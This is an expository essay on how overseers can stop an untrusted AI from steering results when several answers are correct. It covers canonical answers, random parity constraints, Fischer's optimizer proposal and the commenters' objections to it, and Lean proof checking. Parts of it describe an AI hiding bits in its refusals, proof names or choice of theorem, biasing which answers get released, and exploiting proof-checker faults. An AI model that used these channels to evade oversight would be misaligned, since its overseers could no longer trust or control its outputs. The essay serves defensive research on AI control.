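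The AI still has some choice because it can refuse to answer. In a run of 2,000 questions that stops at the first refusal, it can refuse at any one of the questions or not at all, which gives it 2,001 options, or about 11 bits (log₂ 2,001). If the AI instead proved in one conversation that a complete answer was the canonical one, it could only answer or refuse, which is one bit.

For NP-complete problems, an overseer probably cannot limit the conversation to a number of rounds that stays fixed as the problem grows. *Pseudo-deterministic Proofs* extends the 1996 result to such conversations and shows that, if they existed for NP-complete problems, the hierarchy would collapse to its third level. The proof first finds one string of random numbers that works for every input of a given length, which reduces the conversation to a certificate, and then repeats the tournament argument.

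One well-known problem, finding an isomorphism between two graphs, does have a short conversation. A graph is a set of dots with lines between some of them, and an isomorphism matches the dots of one graph to the dots of another so that the lines match too. Suppose the first graph is the chain 1–2–3 and the second is the chain 2–1–3. There are two isomorphisms, and both send the middle dot of the first chain, dot 2, to the middle dot of the second, dot 1. They differ in which end goes to which, so the answerer has one bit of choice. The alphabetically first isomorphism sends dot 1 of the first graph to dot 2 of the second. The prover has to show that no isomorphism sends dot 1 to dot 1, the only earlier option.

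To check this, the verifier secretly flips a coin, taking the first graph on heads and the second on tails. It marks dot 1, shuffles the labels of the other dots, and asks the prover which graph it started from. The prover can always tell, because the marked dot is at an end in the first graph and in the middle in the second. If the prover had instead offered the other isomorphism, which sends dot 1 to dot 3, it would also have had to show that dot 1 could not go to dot 2. With dot 1 marked in the first graph and dot 2 in the second, both graphs are chains with a mark at one end, so the prover could only guess. Its chance of guessing right in all 20 such tests would be about one in a million.

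For larger graphs, the verifier runs tests like these at every dot, and it can run them all at once, so the number of rounds stays the same. The prover only needs to be able to tell whether two graphs are isomorphic, which is far less than the sum-check protocol requires. Together with the result on NP-complete problems, this implies that graph isomorphism is not NP-complete unless the hierarchy collapses.

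### Algorithms that always give the same answer

The overseer would not need a proof of designation if it had an algorithm that reliably produced the canonical answer. The pseudo-deterministic algorithms mentioned earlier are meant to do that. Gat and Goldwasser (2011), in *Probabilistic Search Algorithms with Unique Answers and Their Cryptographic Applications*, called them Bellagio algorithms and required them to run in polynomial time. In the standard definition, each question x that has a solution has a canonical one, s(x), and the algorithm A satisfies

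Pr[A(x) = s(x)] ≥ 2/3.

The probability is over the algorithm's own random numbers. Goldreich (2025) explains in *Multi-pseudodeterministic algorithms* that running the algorithm several times and taking the most common output makes an error as rare as one likes.

Gat and Goldwasser were thinking of situations in which people distrust whoever supplies the answer. One of their uses is checking work that someone has handed to other computers, where a single expected answer makes it possible to compare the results. Another is choosing the public numbers on which a cryptographic system depends. An authority could publish valid numbers to which it secretly holds a trapdoor, and the other users could not tell. *Pseudo-deterministic Proofs* suggests having the authority prove that its numbers are the canonical ones, which would show users that it had not picked them for the trapdoor. An AI that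 can choose among correct answers poses the same problem as this authority.

Gat and Goldwasser also showed that the problems with such an algorithm are exactly those whose solutions a computer can construct from the answers to yes-or-no questions that a randomised algorithm answers reliably. The interactive-proof oracle relies on a similar fact, with the verifier in place of the randomised algorithm. In both cases each question needs a definite answer, since otherwise different runs can produce different solutions.

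Prime numbers are the standard hard case. A search can find a prime of 1,000 binary digits by testing random numbers of that length until one passes a primality test. About one in 700 is prime and the test runs in polynomial time, so both finding and checking are easy. But there are about 2⁹⁹⁰ such primes, so an answerer has about 990 bits of choice in which one it gives, and two runs of the search will practically never find the same prime.

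The natural canonical answer is the smallest prime of the required length. An overseer can look for it by testing each number in turn from the bottom of the range, and *Finding Primes Pseudodeterministically* (2023) remarks that this would probably work quickly. Cramér's conjecture, an old, unproved claim about gaps between primes, implies that the search takes at most about n² tests for a prime of n digits. The best proven bound for a method without randomness is far weaker, at about 2^(n/2) steps, or 2⁵⁰⁰ for 1,000 digits, according to Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023) in *Polynomial-Time Pseudodeterministic Construction of Primes*. In practice, then, an overseer can very likely find a canonical prime, but no one has proved that the search is always fast.

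Gat and Goldwasser's main open problem was to find a pseudo-deterministic method for finding primes. Oliveira and Santhanam (2016), in *Pseudodeterministic Constructions in Subexponential Time*, made the first real progress by considering whether randomised algorithms can quickly solve a particular very hard problem. If they can, they can also quickly find the smallest prime of any length. If they can't, the problem's hardness yields a fairly short list of numbers that look random to any fast test. Because primes are common, such a list must contain one, and the algorithm outputs the first prime on it. The argument doesn't require knowing which case holds. However, the second case works only for infinitely many lengths, perhaps with long gaps between them, and it takes more than polynomial time.

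Chen and colleagues reduced the running time to polynomial by applying a similar argument repeatedly to the search for primes itself. At each step, either a fast canonical method exists for the current length, or there is a quicker way to construct a longer prime, and after enough steps one of the lengths must have a fast method. Their result, too, holds only for infinitely many lengths. At the other lengths the algorithm may report failure, but it almost never outputs a prime other than the canonical one, so an overseer who uses it is very unlikely to get an answer that somebody else chose.

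The canonical prime depends on the code of the primality test, so two tests that always agree on which numbers are prime can lead to different canonical primes. Whoever writes the test therefore has some influence over which prime is canonical, and the overseer should not let the answerer write it.

Chen and colleagues noted that no known pseudo-deterministic method worked for every length, even in subexponential time, which can be slower than polynomial time but is far faster than 2^(n/2) steps. Later work has applied the technique to other problems. *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries* (2026) adapts it to construct functions that only very large circuits can compute, again for infinitely many lengths. Irreducible polynomials, which, like primes, have no smaller factors, have been easier to construct. *Finite Fields* (2026) credits Rai with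 a pseudo-deterministic construction for every degree. According to *Pseudodeterministic Algorithms for Minimum Cut Problems* (2025), it is still an open question which problems have efficient methods of this kind.

The evidence so far depends on unproved beliefs about the hierarchy, or on the limits of what number theorists can prove. Outright proofs are possible in a simpler setting, which counts only how many input digits an algorithm reads. Suppose the task is to find the position of a 1 in a string of N digits, at least half of which are 1s. Whatever the string's length, a random search reads at most two digits on average, and checking an answer takes one. But any algorithm that settles on a canonical position has to read on the order of √N digits, or about a thousand for a string of a million, even on a quantum computer. Aaronson, Gur and Li (2026) recount this result from earlier work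 in *Pseudo-Deterministic Quantum Algorithms*.

Aaronson and colleagues also show that the difficulty of checking an answer affects how many looks a canonical answer requires. If finding an answer takes R looks and checking one takes V, a quantum computer can get a canonical answer with about (R + V) × √N looks. An easy check therefore limits the number of looks needed, though that number can still be large. When checking takes many looks, a canonical answer can require more. Their example divides the input into a fixed number of blocks, say 20, and forms a secret 20-digit string by recording whether each block contains an odd or even number of 1s. The task is to name any string other than the secret one. A random guess fails about one time in a million. An algorithm that gives the same correct answer every time needs some information about the secret, and getting it requires reading a fixed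 share of the whole input.

An algorithm can need far fewer samples if it may return either of two correct answers instead of always the same one. Suppose an overseer wants to know what share of a huge population has some property, to within ten percentage points. A modest random sample gives an estimate that is very probably within one point of the truth, and the algorithm rounds it to the nearest ten. If the true share is 52%, the result is 50% on practically every run. If it is 55%, some runs give 50% and others 60%, and both are correct. Goldreich shows that rounding always leaves at most two likely answers, and so at most one bit of choice, while an algorithm that always returned the same answer would need exponentially many samples.

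### Questions with one correct answer

This trouble doesn't arise when only one answer is correct, because checking that an answer is correct then also proves that it is the designated one. Factorising any whole number greater than 1 leaves the answerer only the order of the primes to choose, as in the earlier example with two primes. The prime factors of 2,310 are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, which can be listed in 120 orders, giving the answerer almost 7 bits of choice until the overseer sorts them. The overseer multiplies the factors, tests each for primality and sorts them, and the fundamental theorem of arithmetic guarantees that no other sorted list would pass. *Finite Fields* makes the same point about polynomials, where a random method may find the factors in any order but sorting them gives a fixed output.

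Factorisation also rules out a false "no". If the overseer asks whether a number has a prime factor below 1,000, the complete factorisation proves the answer either way. An answerer that can factor the number can prove a "no" without long conversations, and its only alternative to answering correctly is to refuse to answer.

A correct answer can be hard to find even when it is the only one. Valiant and Vazirani used random constraints that tend to leave a single solution to show that satisfiability remains hard even for formulas with at most one satisfying assignment. *Pseudo-deterministic Proofs* distinguishes their question from its own, which is whether one solution can be singled out when a formula has many.

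The overseer also has to know that the answer is the only one, and for formulas this is as hard to check as whether an answer comes first. In the formula G above, the all-ones assignment is the only satisfying assignment exactly when F is unsatisfiable, so a fast test for uniqueness would again decide every question in coNP. The overseer therefore needs a source other than the answer itself to establish that it is unique. For factorisation that source is a theorem, while the solver of a printed sudoku has to trust the person who set the puzzle.

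## Random selection among correct answers

A canonical answer is hard to confirm because the overseer has to rule out every correct answer that would rank ahead of it. Random selection does not rank the answers, so the overseer does not have to rule any out. But the draw has to give every correct answer a chance of being chosen, including any that only the answerer could find.

When correct answers are common, the overseer can find one without the answerer by testing random candidates. Random search for large primes, for example, gives every prime of the chosen length the same chance of being selected. Random search is infeasible when correct answers are rare. If only 1,024 of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 binary digits are correct, the overseer would need about 2⁹⁰ tests to find one, so the untrusted answerer has to do the searching.

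### Lists that the answerer writes

The overseer could ask the answerer for a list of correct answers and pick one at random. Suppose 1,024 investment plans meet a client's requirements, and ten of them buy shares in a company that the answerer favours. Picking at random from all 1,024 plans would select one of those ten about 1% of the time. But if the overseer asks for a list of eight, the answerer can list eight of its ten favourites, and the company gets the money whichever one the overseer picks. Checking the list doesn't help, because all eight plans are correct.

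A longer list limits the damage. The ten favourites make up about 2% of a list of 512 and 1% of the complete list. An overseer who knows that there are 1,024 plans can insist on seeing them all. But the overseer usually doesn't know the number, and confirming that a list leaves nothing out is as hard in general as confirming that an answer comes first. Many sets of correct answers are also far too large to list.

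### Random constraints

*NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions* (Valiant and Vazirani, 1986) uses random constraints to narrow a set of solutions without listing them. About half of all candidates meet each constraint, and the overseer adds constraints until roughly one correct answer remains.

For strings of binary digits, a constraint can be on parity. The overseer tosses a coin for each position to decide whether to include it, then tosses once more to decide whether the included positions must contain an even or an odd number of 1s. The earlier formula (a or b or c) has seven satisfying assignments. If the first constraint requires an even number of 1s among a and c, then 010, 101 and 111 remain. If the second requires an even number among b and c, only 111 remains.

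The random toss for even or odd matters more to an overseer than to a complexity theorist. Posov (2006), in *Valiant-Vazirani Theorem*, proves the result using only constraints that require an even number. A string of zeros meets every such constraint, so whenever it is a correct answer, it would survive every draw. The toss gives it the same chance as any other string.

With 1,024 correct answers and 10 constraints, each answer survives with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024, so on average one is left. If the answers survive independently of one another, the chance that exactly one does is

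1,024 × (1/1,024) × (1,023/1,024)¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.37.

The chance that none survives is also about 37%, and in the remaining 26% of draws the answerer has two or more to choose from. Extra constraints make a surplus less likely but leave more draws empty:

| Constraints | No survivor | Exactly one | More than one | More than one, if any survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 11 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
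| 12 | 78% | 19% | 3% | 12% |
| 13 | 88% | 11% | under 1% | 6% |

An overseer cannot use a truly random rule for which strings survive, because it would need separate random bits for every possible string and be far too long to write down (Bun 2023, *Lecture Notes 18*). Parity constraints are short, but they guarantee independence only between any two strings, not among all of them. For this weaker randomness, Bun proves that k constraints leave exactly one correct answer with probability at least 1/8 if the correct set has between 2ᵏ⁻² and 2ᵏ⁻¹ members.

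For 1,024 answers, that covers 11 or 12 constraints but not 10. The inequality in the proof gives a lower bound of 25% for 11 constraints and 0.1% for 10. The true figure for 10 can be much higher. It is 29% if the 1,024 answers come from ten independent either-or choices, such as the choices of wording in the page of medical advice.

When nobody knows how many correct answers there are, the overseer has to guess the number of constraints, and the theorem's guarantee for strings of n digits falls further, to 1/(8n), or one in 800 for 100 digits. Posov instead builds a series of questions, adding one constraint at a time, so that one question in the series has a single solution with probability above 1/8. Six independent series raise the chance above one half. That is enough for Valiant and Vazirani's purpose, but an overseer would not know which question had the single solution.

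A much better method probably doesn't exist. Dell, Kabanets and colleagues show in *Is Valiant–Vazirani's Isolation Probability Improvable?* that if an efficient procedure could leave exactly one solution with probability above 2/3 for every satisfiable formula, small circuits could solve every problem in NP, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. For a natural class of methods that treat the formula as a black box, they prove without any such assumption that the chance of leaving exactly one solution cannot exceed a constant divided by n. An overseer with access to an answerer can avoid this limit by varying the number of constraints until answers stop coming, as the faster version of Christiano's scheme does, but the overseer then depends on the answerer to submit an answer whenever one exists.

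### Giving every answer the same chance

Every correct answer is equally likely to satisfy the parity constraints, but not necessarily equally likely to be the only one that does. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani showed that a randomised algorithm can draw each solution with exactly equal probability in polynomial time if it can consult a solver for problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. With only an NP solver, they could make the probabilities almost equal. *Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle* (Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank, 1998) achieved exactly equal probabilities with an NP solver.

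Their algorithm uses a random function to sort the correct answers into cells, much as parity constraints do. The function must keep every cell below 2n² answers, where n is the number of digits in an answer. For 100-digit answers, that limit is 20,000. The algorithm picks a cell at random, uses the solver to list every answer in it, and draws a random number from 1 to 2n². If the list has an answer at that position, the algorithm returns it. Otherwise it reports failure.

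Allowing some draws to fail gives every correct answer the same chance of being chosen. Suppose two cells hold the eight primes between 10 and 40, with 11, 13 and 17 in one and the remaining five in the other. If the overseer picked a cell at random and then a prime from it, 11 would have a one in six chance and 19 only one in ten. If the overseer instead picks a cell, draws a number from 1 to 6 and takes the prime at that position, every prime has a chance of 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12, and a third of the draws fail because the position is empty. Bellare and colleagues prove that their algorithm fails at most 80% of the time, so 20 attempts all fail at most about once in 90 runs.

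Making the chances exactly equal adds little for an overseer, because the almost equal chances were already exponentially close to equal. Bellare and colleagues note that almost equal chances are enough for most of the uses they survey. *A Scalable and Nearly Uniform Generator of SAT Witnesses* adapts their algorithm for practical use, giving up exact uniformity, and reports more evenly spread solutions than the best competing method that could handle problems of similar size.

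All of these results assume a solver that never lies. If an untrusted answerer replaces it, the overseer can check each answer on the answerer's list but not whether the list is complete. An answerer that leaves 29 out of its cell prevents 29 from being selected. The other seven primes each keep their 1/12 chance, and the chance of failure rises from 4/12 to 5/12. The overseer also has to draw the number after the answerer commits to its list, or the answerer could put a favourite in the winning position.

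### What the overseer has to check

Checking whether a digital answer meets a constraint is easy because it only requires counting 1s. Checking whether the answer is correct may take a millisecond or a month, but the constraints are nearly useless without that check. Ten constraints reduce 1,024 correct answers to about one, but they reduce the 2¹⁰⁰ possible 100-bit strings only to about 2⁹⁰. An overseer who accepted any string that met the constraints would leave the answerer about 90 bits of choice, almost all of it among wrong answers.

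Listing one of Bellare's cells can require up to 20,000 correctness checks, which take 20 seconds at a millisecond each or about ten working years at an hour each. A draw by random constraints needs at most one check. An honest answerer submits nothing when no correct answer survives the constraints, so the overseer runs only one check even if several draws come up empty first. A dishonest answerer could waste the overseer's time with wrong answers that meet the constraints, but the first one reveals the dishonesty, and the overseer can stop there.

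Random constraints therefore require far less checking than asking for an answer bit by bit. An expert who needs an hour to check an answer and 500 hours to produce one could save time with a draw, but not with the 2010 scheme, whose 2,000 checks would take 2,000 hours. The answerer must do more work, however. If it can only write correct answers and then see whether they meet ten constraints, it will need about a thousand attempts.

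### Choice by refusal

An answerer can still influence the result by declining to answer. Suppose that each draw of constraints leaves exactly one correct answer, and that the overseer draws again whenever the answerer reports finding none. An answerer that can decline seven draws unnoticed has eight answers to choose from, or log₂ 8 = 3 bits of choice. If it can see all eight draws in advance, it takes the best answer. If they come one at a time, it cannot go back to an answer it has passed over, but it can wait for the kind it wants. If one correct answer in 100 suits its purpose, its chance of getting such an answer released rises from 1% to 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%.

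Whether the overseer notices depends on whether they know the number of correct answers. With 1,024 correct answers and 11 constraints, only 39% of draws leave any answer, so an answerer needs about 20 draws to see eight answers. Under the independence assumed earlier, an honest answerer would get no answer from 19 draws in a row only about once in 13,000 attempts. An overseer who knew the number of correct answers would become suspicious long before that. One who didn't might conclude there were fewer correct answers than expected and remove a constraint.

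An overseer can get a reliable estimate of that number even from an untrusted program. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024) describes a checker for programs that estimate how many assignments satisfy a formula. The checker and the untrusted program receive the same random seed, and the program returns a certificate with its count. Whatever the program does, the checker accepts a wrong count with probability at most δ, which is set beforehand. But the answerer may be unable to find a correct answer even when many exist, so a refusal may still be an honest failure on a hard problem.

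Requiring a proof for every "no" would deal with this, though verified checkers for such proofs are still an active area of research, according to *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*. A simpler precaution is to make one draw and accept the outcome. The answerer's only remaining choice is whether to answer, which is one bit. It can't make a favoured answer more likely to be drawn, but it can withhold all the others. If it does, 99 questions in 100 go unanswered and the overseer receives only favoured answers.

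### Fischer's proposal for a dangerous optimizer

In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Fischer (2024) applies random constraints to an AI he calls the Oracle. The Oracle is very good at finding outputs that score well on a given measure, but it may secretly pursue another goal. Fischer aims to rule out enough of the acceptable answers that the dangerous ones are gone and some harmless ones remain, rather than to narrow them to a single answer.

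Let S be the set of outputs that are good enough, and let D be the outputs in S that are dangerous because they also serve the Oracle's own goal. Fischer argues that outputs good enough to serve a second, demanding goal must be rare, so D is much smaller than S. The overseer picks a random hash function, which assigns each output a number from 0 to m − 1, and accepts only outputs in S whose number is 0. The chance of accepting at least one dangerous output is at most |D|/m, and about |S|/m outputs are accepted in total. The overseer therefore needs an m much larger than |D| but smaller than |S|.

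If S has 2⁵⁰ members and D has 2²⁰, the overseer could set m to 2³⁵. About 33,000 acceptable outputs would survive, leaving the Oracle about 15 bits of choice, and the chance that any surviving output was dangerous would be at most about one in 33,000. If the overseer raised m to |S|, about one output would survive, and the method would amount to drawing at random from S. Fischer compares this to a quantilizer, a design for an AI that picks at random from its better options instead of taking the best.

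Fischer does not know how to choose m in practice. He suggests estimating the size of S from easier problems with known solutions, and expects the gap between |D| and |S| to be wide enough to tolerate large errors. An overseer may be tempted to lower m when the Oracle returns nothing. If the Oracle in the example withheld its answers while the overseer halved m 15 times, it would end up with one dangerous output available on average. To guard against this, Fischer suggests comparing several different Oracles, though he concedes that they might all adopt the same deceptive strategy.

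In the comments on *How to safely use an optimizer*, a reader named Lucius pointed out that the Oracle controls one bit per question by choosing whether to answer, and wondered whether it could conquer the world with a kilobyte of such bits. Fischer agreed, and added that the problem could be worse if the Oracle's silences also led people to ask more questions, or different ones. Fischer is right to worry about this, because the constraints don't protect the overseer's choice of what to ask next.

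Lucius also asked which problems people can specify precisely enough for a program to check the solutions, and whether solving those could save the world. He leaned towards yes and gave research leading to brain augmentation as an example, though he could imagine a sceptic disagreeing. Fischer granted that his approach is useful only as far as validation is easier than generation. He added that the validator need not be a formal proof checker and could be a slow program such as a large language model. It must still be reliable, because every wrong answer that the model would pass becomes part of S. Another commenter noted that extra constraints might force the overseer to build a stronger AI than the task itself requires. Fischer replied that it is hard to find the weakest system that can do a task, especially if systems pretend to be weaker than they are.

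The objection to random selection that is hardest to answer came from the writer gwern, who argued that dangerous answers are not rare. He imagines an Oracle that produces a plan for curing cancer, with a long list of commands for renting computers and storing results in a MongoDB database. The overseer asks dozens of times and finds nothing suspicious in any version. But every version leaves the database with its default password, and within a day strangers have copied the Oracle and put it online. This happens without any scheming by the Oracle, because most plans are insecure and nobody asked for a secure one.

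Fischer answered that ordinary security failures are easier to guard against than a superintelligent adversary, and that he would not run such a plan on a machine connected to the Oracle. gwern then argued that even one bit of scheming could be decisive, because the Oracle might only have to choose between MongoDB and PostgreSQL, a database with safer defaults. Another commenter objected that when two outputs survive, the Oracle picks between two whole random plans and can't set the one detail its scheme depends on.

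The arithmetic supports the second commenter. An answerer needs very little steering to pick a plan with a weakness that is common among correct answers. If half of all acceptable plans use MongoDB, a choice between two random plans raises the chance of getting it from 50% to only 75%, but the three bits that an answerer gains from seven unnoticed refusals would raise it to 99.6%.

Fischer's method works better against sabotage that takes ingenuity. One commenter worried about a backdoor that depends on a particular piece of code, a subtle compiler bug and a hardware timing fault all at once. Fischer replied that such backdoors should be very rare among valid programs, so random constraints would almost certainly remove them. Random constraints don't protect against a flaw that most valid programs share.

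The same difficulty applies to ambitious goals. A commenter doubted that dangerous outputs could be rare among plans large enough to change the world's prospects, since most such plans involve technology that could also be used to take over the world. Another pointed out that a correct design can harm people who don't understand it, as a nuclear power plant could have harmed James Watt if nobody had told him about radioactivity. Fischer accepts that his method suits only goals that most acceptable outputs would achieve safely. For other goals, the overseer has to tighten the requirement, for example by demanding a secure password, and can do so only for dangers somebody has thought of.

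## Formal proofs

Proof-checking programs of the kind Christiano and Yudkowsky had in mind already exist. In a proof assistant, a person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the software checks every step against a small set of logical rules. Most of the cases below involve Lean, the proof assistant that OpenAI used to check much of the mathematics its models produced in 2026.

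### What the kernel checks

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) illustrates Lean with the theorem that if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. The proof is written as two commands, the first of which derives a ≤ c and the second of which uses that to conclude a ≤ c + 1. Lean turns the commands into a proof term, a full derivation that gives the rule or earlier theorem behind each step. A small program called the kernel then checks the term without using the commands. The overseer therefore doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the commands, or the complicated software that interprets them, because the kernel rejects a faulty term wherever it came from.

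The kernel checks the proof term step by step, so a proof that is twice as long usually takes about twice as long to check. The time needed to find a proof can grow much faster. If a prover could apply any of 100 known lemmas at each step, there would be 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ sequences of ten steps and 10⁴⁰ sequences of 20 steps. Trying all the ten-step sequences at a billion per second would take over 3,000 years. A good prover tries only a tiny share of the possible sequences, but no established method avoids exponential growth on every theorem.

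On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The hypothesis holds that a common form of satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. A computer can translate the search for a proof of limited length into a satisfiability problem, so if experts confirm the disproof, the worst-case search time might grow more slowly than exponentially, though perhaps still faster than any polynomial.

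Calculations are an exception to the rule about checking time. A single step can require the kernel to confirm the result of a calculation, and a calculation that takes one line to write may run for hours. An overseer therefore needs a time limit and has to reject any proof that exceeds it.

The length that matters is that of the proof as written, which can prove a lemma once and use it many times. The logician George Boolos gave an inference that can be derived in a few pages with lemmas, and showed that any derivation without them would be too long to write down in the physical universe. By Aryal's calculation, some proofs in mathlib, Lean's main library, would grow by a factor of between 2³⁰⁰ and 2⁴⁵⁰ if they had to repeat the argument for each intermediate claim every time they used it.

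OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics in Lean has 524 projects and 26 million lines. A person looking at one line per second for eight hours a day would need more than three and a half working years to get through it. Aryal compiled a random sample of 96 projects, containing about 36,000 theorems, on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. Compiling includes building the proof terms, so it takes more computation than the kernel's check alone. The laptop had too little memory for the whole library, and Aryal left out one further project because it stalled for more than 45 minutes.

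An earlier OpenAI release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, came out in August 2026. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured the release's Lean proofs at 20.6 megabytes, or about 173 million bits. Christiano's slower method would need about 345 million questions to extract a text of that length, which would take over 6,500 years at ten minutes per question. His faster method would need fewer than 60 questions.

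### The fact, the proof and the choice of theorem

If the overseer writes the theorem and releases only whether the kernel accepted a proof, the answerer has at most one bit of choice, as with Yudkowsky's provability oracle. The overseer can also invite a proof of the theorem's negation without giving the answerer more choice, because a sound kernel with consistent axioms never accepts proofs of both. The answerer can still only prove whichever one is provable or give no proof.

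Releasing the proof text gives the answerer far more choice, because any theorem that can be proved has many proofs. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example about symmetric matrices, which are square tables of numbers that read the same across the diagonal. The theorem is that when such a matrix is multiplied by itself, the sum of the result's diagonal entries is never negative. For the matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c), the sum is a² + 2b² + c². One correct proof first changes the coordinates so that only the diagonal entries remain, which leaves a sum of squares. They asked a chatbot to write that proof in Lean, but it wrote a different correct proof, which skipped the change of coordinates and obtained a sum of squares directly from the symmetry.

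The same argument can be worded in different ways. The names of intermediate claims don't affect whether the kernel accepts a proof, so an answerer that picks each of 50 names from a list of 1,024 can put a 500-bit message into a valid proof. This part of the choice is easy to remove, since a trusted program can rename the claims in order and delete any that the proof never uses.

The kernel also doesn't test whether a proof is the shortest. In Aryal's sample, 40% of OpenAI's proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib, which human contributors wrote and edited. The kernel accepted all of these proofs. The surplus material isn't evidence of steering, because it is also common in Lean projects that people write for research. ProofOptimizer, a tool that Aryal cites, more than halves the length of AI-written proofs on competition problems.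 The kernel can confirm that the shortened proof is valid, but showing that no shorter one exists is a designation check, which has the difficulty already described for canonical answers. To define "shortest", the overseer would also have to fix the library version, because a proof that can cite a theorem is shorter than one that has to prove it.

An AI that chooses the theorem as well as the proof can convey information through its choice of theorem, without hiding any in the proof. For example, Lean can prove "N is even or N is odd" for every whole number N, so choosing N from the first 2²⁰ whole numbers conveys 20 bits, and Lean's kernel accepts the proof for every choice. In research, the greater danger is that the choice of theorem influences what people study next, which is why Bob objected to letting the AI propose theorems.

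OpenAI's release of October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell who chose the theorems. The company published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, some with alternative proofs of the same result. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If people had posed all 4,000, the model could have influenced the choice of theorems only by withholding proofs of ones it could solve, which is one bit of choice for each. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this.

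OpenAI also selected which results to publish, choosing those it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, argued that the company should also publish the problems the model failed to solve. He was asking for open science, but the list would also help an overseer worried about steering, who needs to see the failures to check whether any are suspicious.

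### What the overseer still has to trust

*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) points out that a successful check establishes a theorem only relative to the kernel, definitions, imported results and axioms. The axioms are the easiest of these to inspect, because Lean can list the ones a theorem depends on. Most of mathlib rests on three standard axioms of classical mathematics. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) presents a large Lean proof written entirely by AI agents and describes an automatic audit with 68 assertions about axioms and 228 assertions that no step is missing.

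Compiled Lean proofs need to be audited because a Lean file can compile with gaps in it. Lean has a placeholder for assuming a result without proving it, which is useful while a proof is unfinished. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that one audit rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs written by an AI model because they relied on this placeholder.

Proof checkers have also had faults. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) is a discussion in which Lean users collected past cases, including one, since repaired, in the kernel itself. These faults matter more when a proof comes from an untrusted source. An honest mathematician is unlikely to hit one by accident, but training an AI to get proofs accepted also rewards it for finding one. Timothy Chow, another participant, recommended deciding explicitly what kind of adversary the check has to withstand. If an AI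 could make the kernel accept a contradiction, it could get any theorem accepted as proved or disproved, as it chose, since everything follows from a contradiction.

Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, adds protection against faults and altered statements. A trusted person writes a file that states the theorem without a proof, and Comparator checks whether the submission proves that same theorem. In December 2025, Rute described it as in beta testing at best. By August 2026, OpenAI was supplying its ten results with settings for Comparator and a second, independent kernel. Whether a term is a valid proof has only one correct answer, so if two kernels disagree, at least one is faulty. The two could still share a fault, but that is less likely than a fault in either one.

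### Whether the statement is the intended one

A kernel checks proofs, not statements, as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) warns, so it cannot determine whether the formal statement is the one the overseer had in mind. For example, a kernel would accept a proof that "every prime number divisible by 10 is greater than a million", which is true because no prime number is divisible by 10. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a 2026 audit that found hundreds of defects in the formal problems researchers use to test AI provers. Some statements were true only because their conditions could never be met, and others lacked an assumption or covered the wrong domain. The auditors certified these defects by machine, so computers can catch some mis-statements.

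Experts also make such mistakes in careful work. The Flyspeck project produced a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the usual stack of oranges, which fills π/√18 of it, or about 74%. As Kallel and El Louadi recount, a reader named Scharf noticed in 2017 that the project had proved a weaker statement than intended. The proved statement bounds the density inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r but lets the constant c depend on the arrangement, while the intended statement uses one c for all arrangements. If that c were 10, say, a radius of 1,000 would guarantee a density below 75.1% for every arrangement. If c can vary, no single radius guarantees this for all of them. The two statements differ only in the order of "for every arrangement" and "there is a constant".

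Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can ever certify that a formal statement matches an informal question. To compare the two, a program would need a formal version of the question, and somebody would then have to judge whether that version was faithful. The argument seems right about certification, but machines could still help. Two teams could formalise a question separately and have the kernel check a proof that their versions are equivalent. This would expose mistakes that only one team had made, though not a misunderstanding they shared.

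The people who judge the statements have much less to read than the kernel has to check. For OpenAI's ten results, the statements total 55.6 kilobytes, about 1/379 the length of the proofs. However, they include 218 new definitions in places where mathlib's well-tested ones could have been used. If 20 of those definitions each had a second version that the overseer would also accept, an answerer that wrote the statements would have 20 bits of choice, much of it among statements that do not mean what the overseer thinks they mean.

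The fourth of the ten results is a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that two infinite groups of a certain kind must be the same if the algebras built from them are the same. A critic soon objected that OpenAI's groups fail one of the conjecture's conditions, and other mathematicians disputed the objection. Kallel and El Louadi find that the formal statement includes the condition and defines it in the standard way, but conclude that reading the statement alone cannot settle such a dispute. This conclusion seems too pessimistic. If the definition is standard and the kernel has accepted a proof that the groups satisfy it, the objection can be right only if the kernel or its axioms are faulty. The other definitions are a more serious concern. The definition of a condition called property (T) may cover fewer cases than the usual one, and only an expert can say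 whether that matters.

The statement of this result is 223 lines long, which Kallel and El Louadi call an afternoon's reading for the right person. But they estimate that certifying all its definitions would take days for a specialist in these algebras who also reads Lean fluently. OpenAI reported spending less than $2,000 on computation per problem, so paying the specialist could cost more than running the AI. Without the AI, though, an overseer would have had to solve the problem, and most of the ten had been open for decades.

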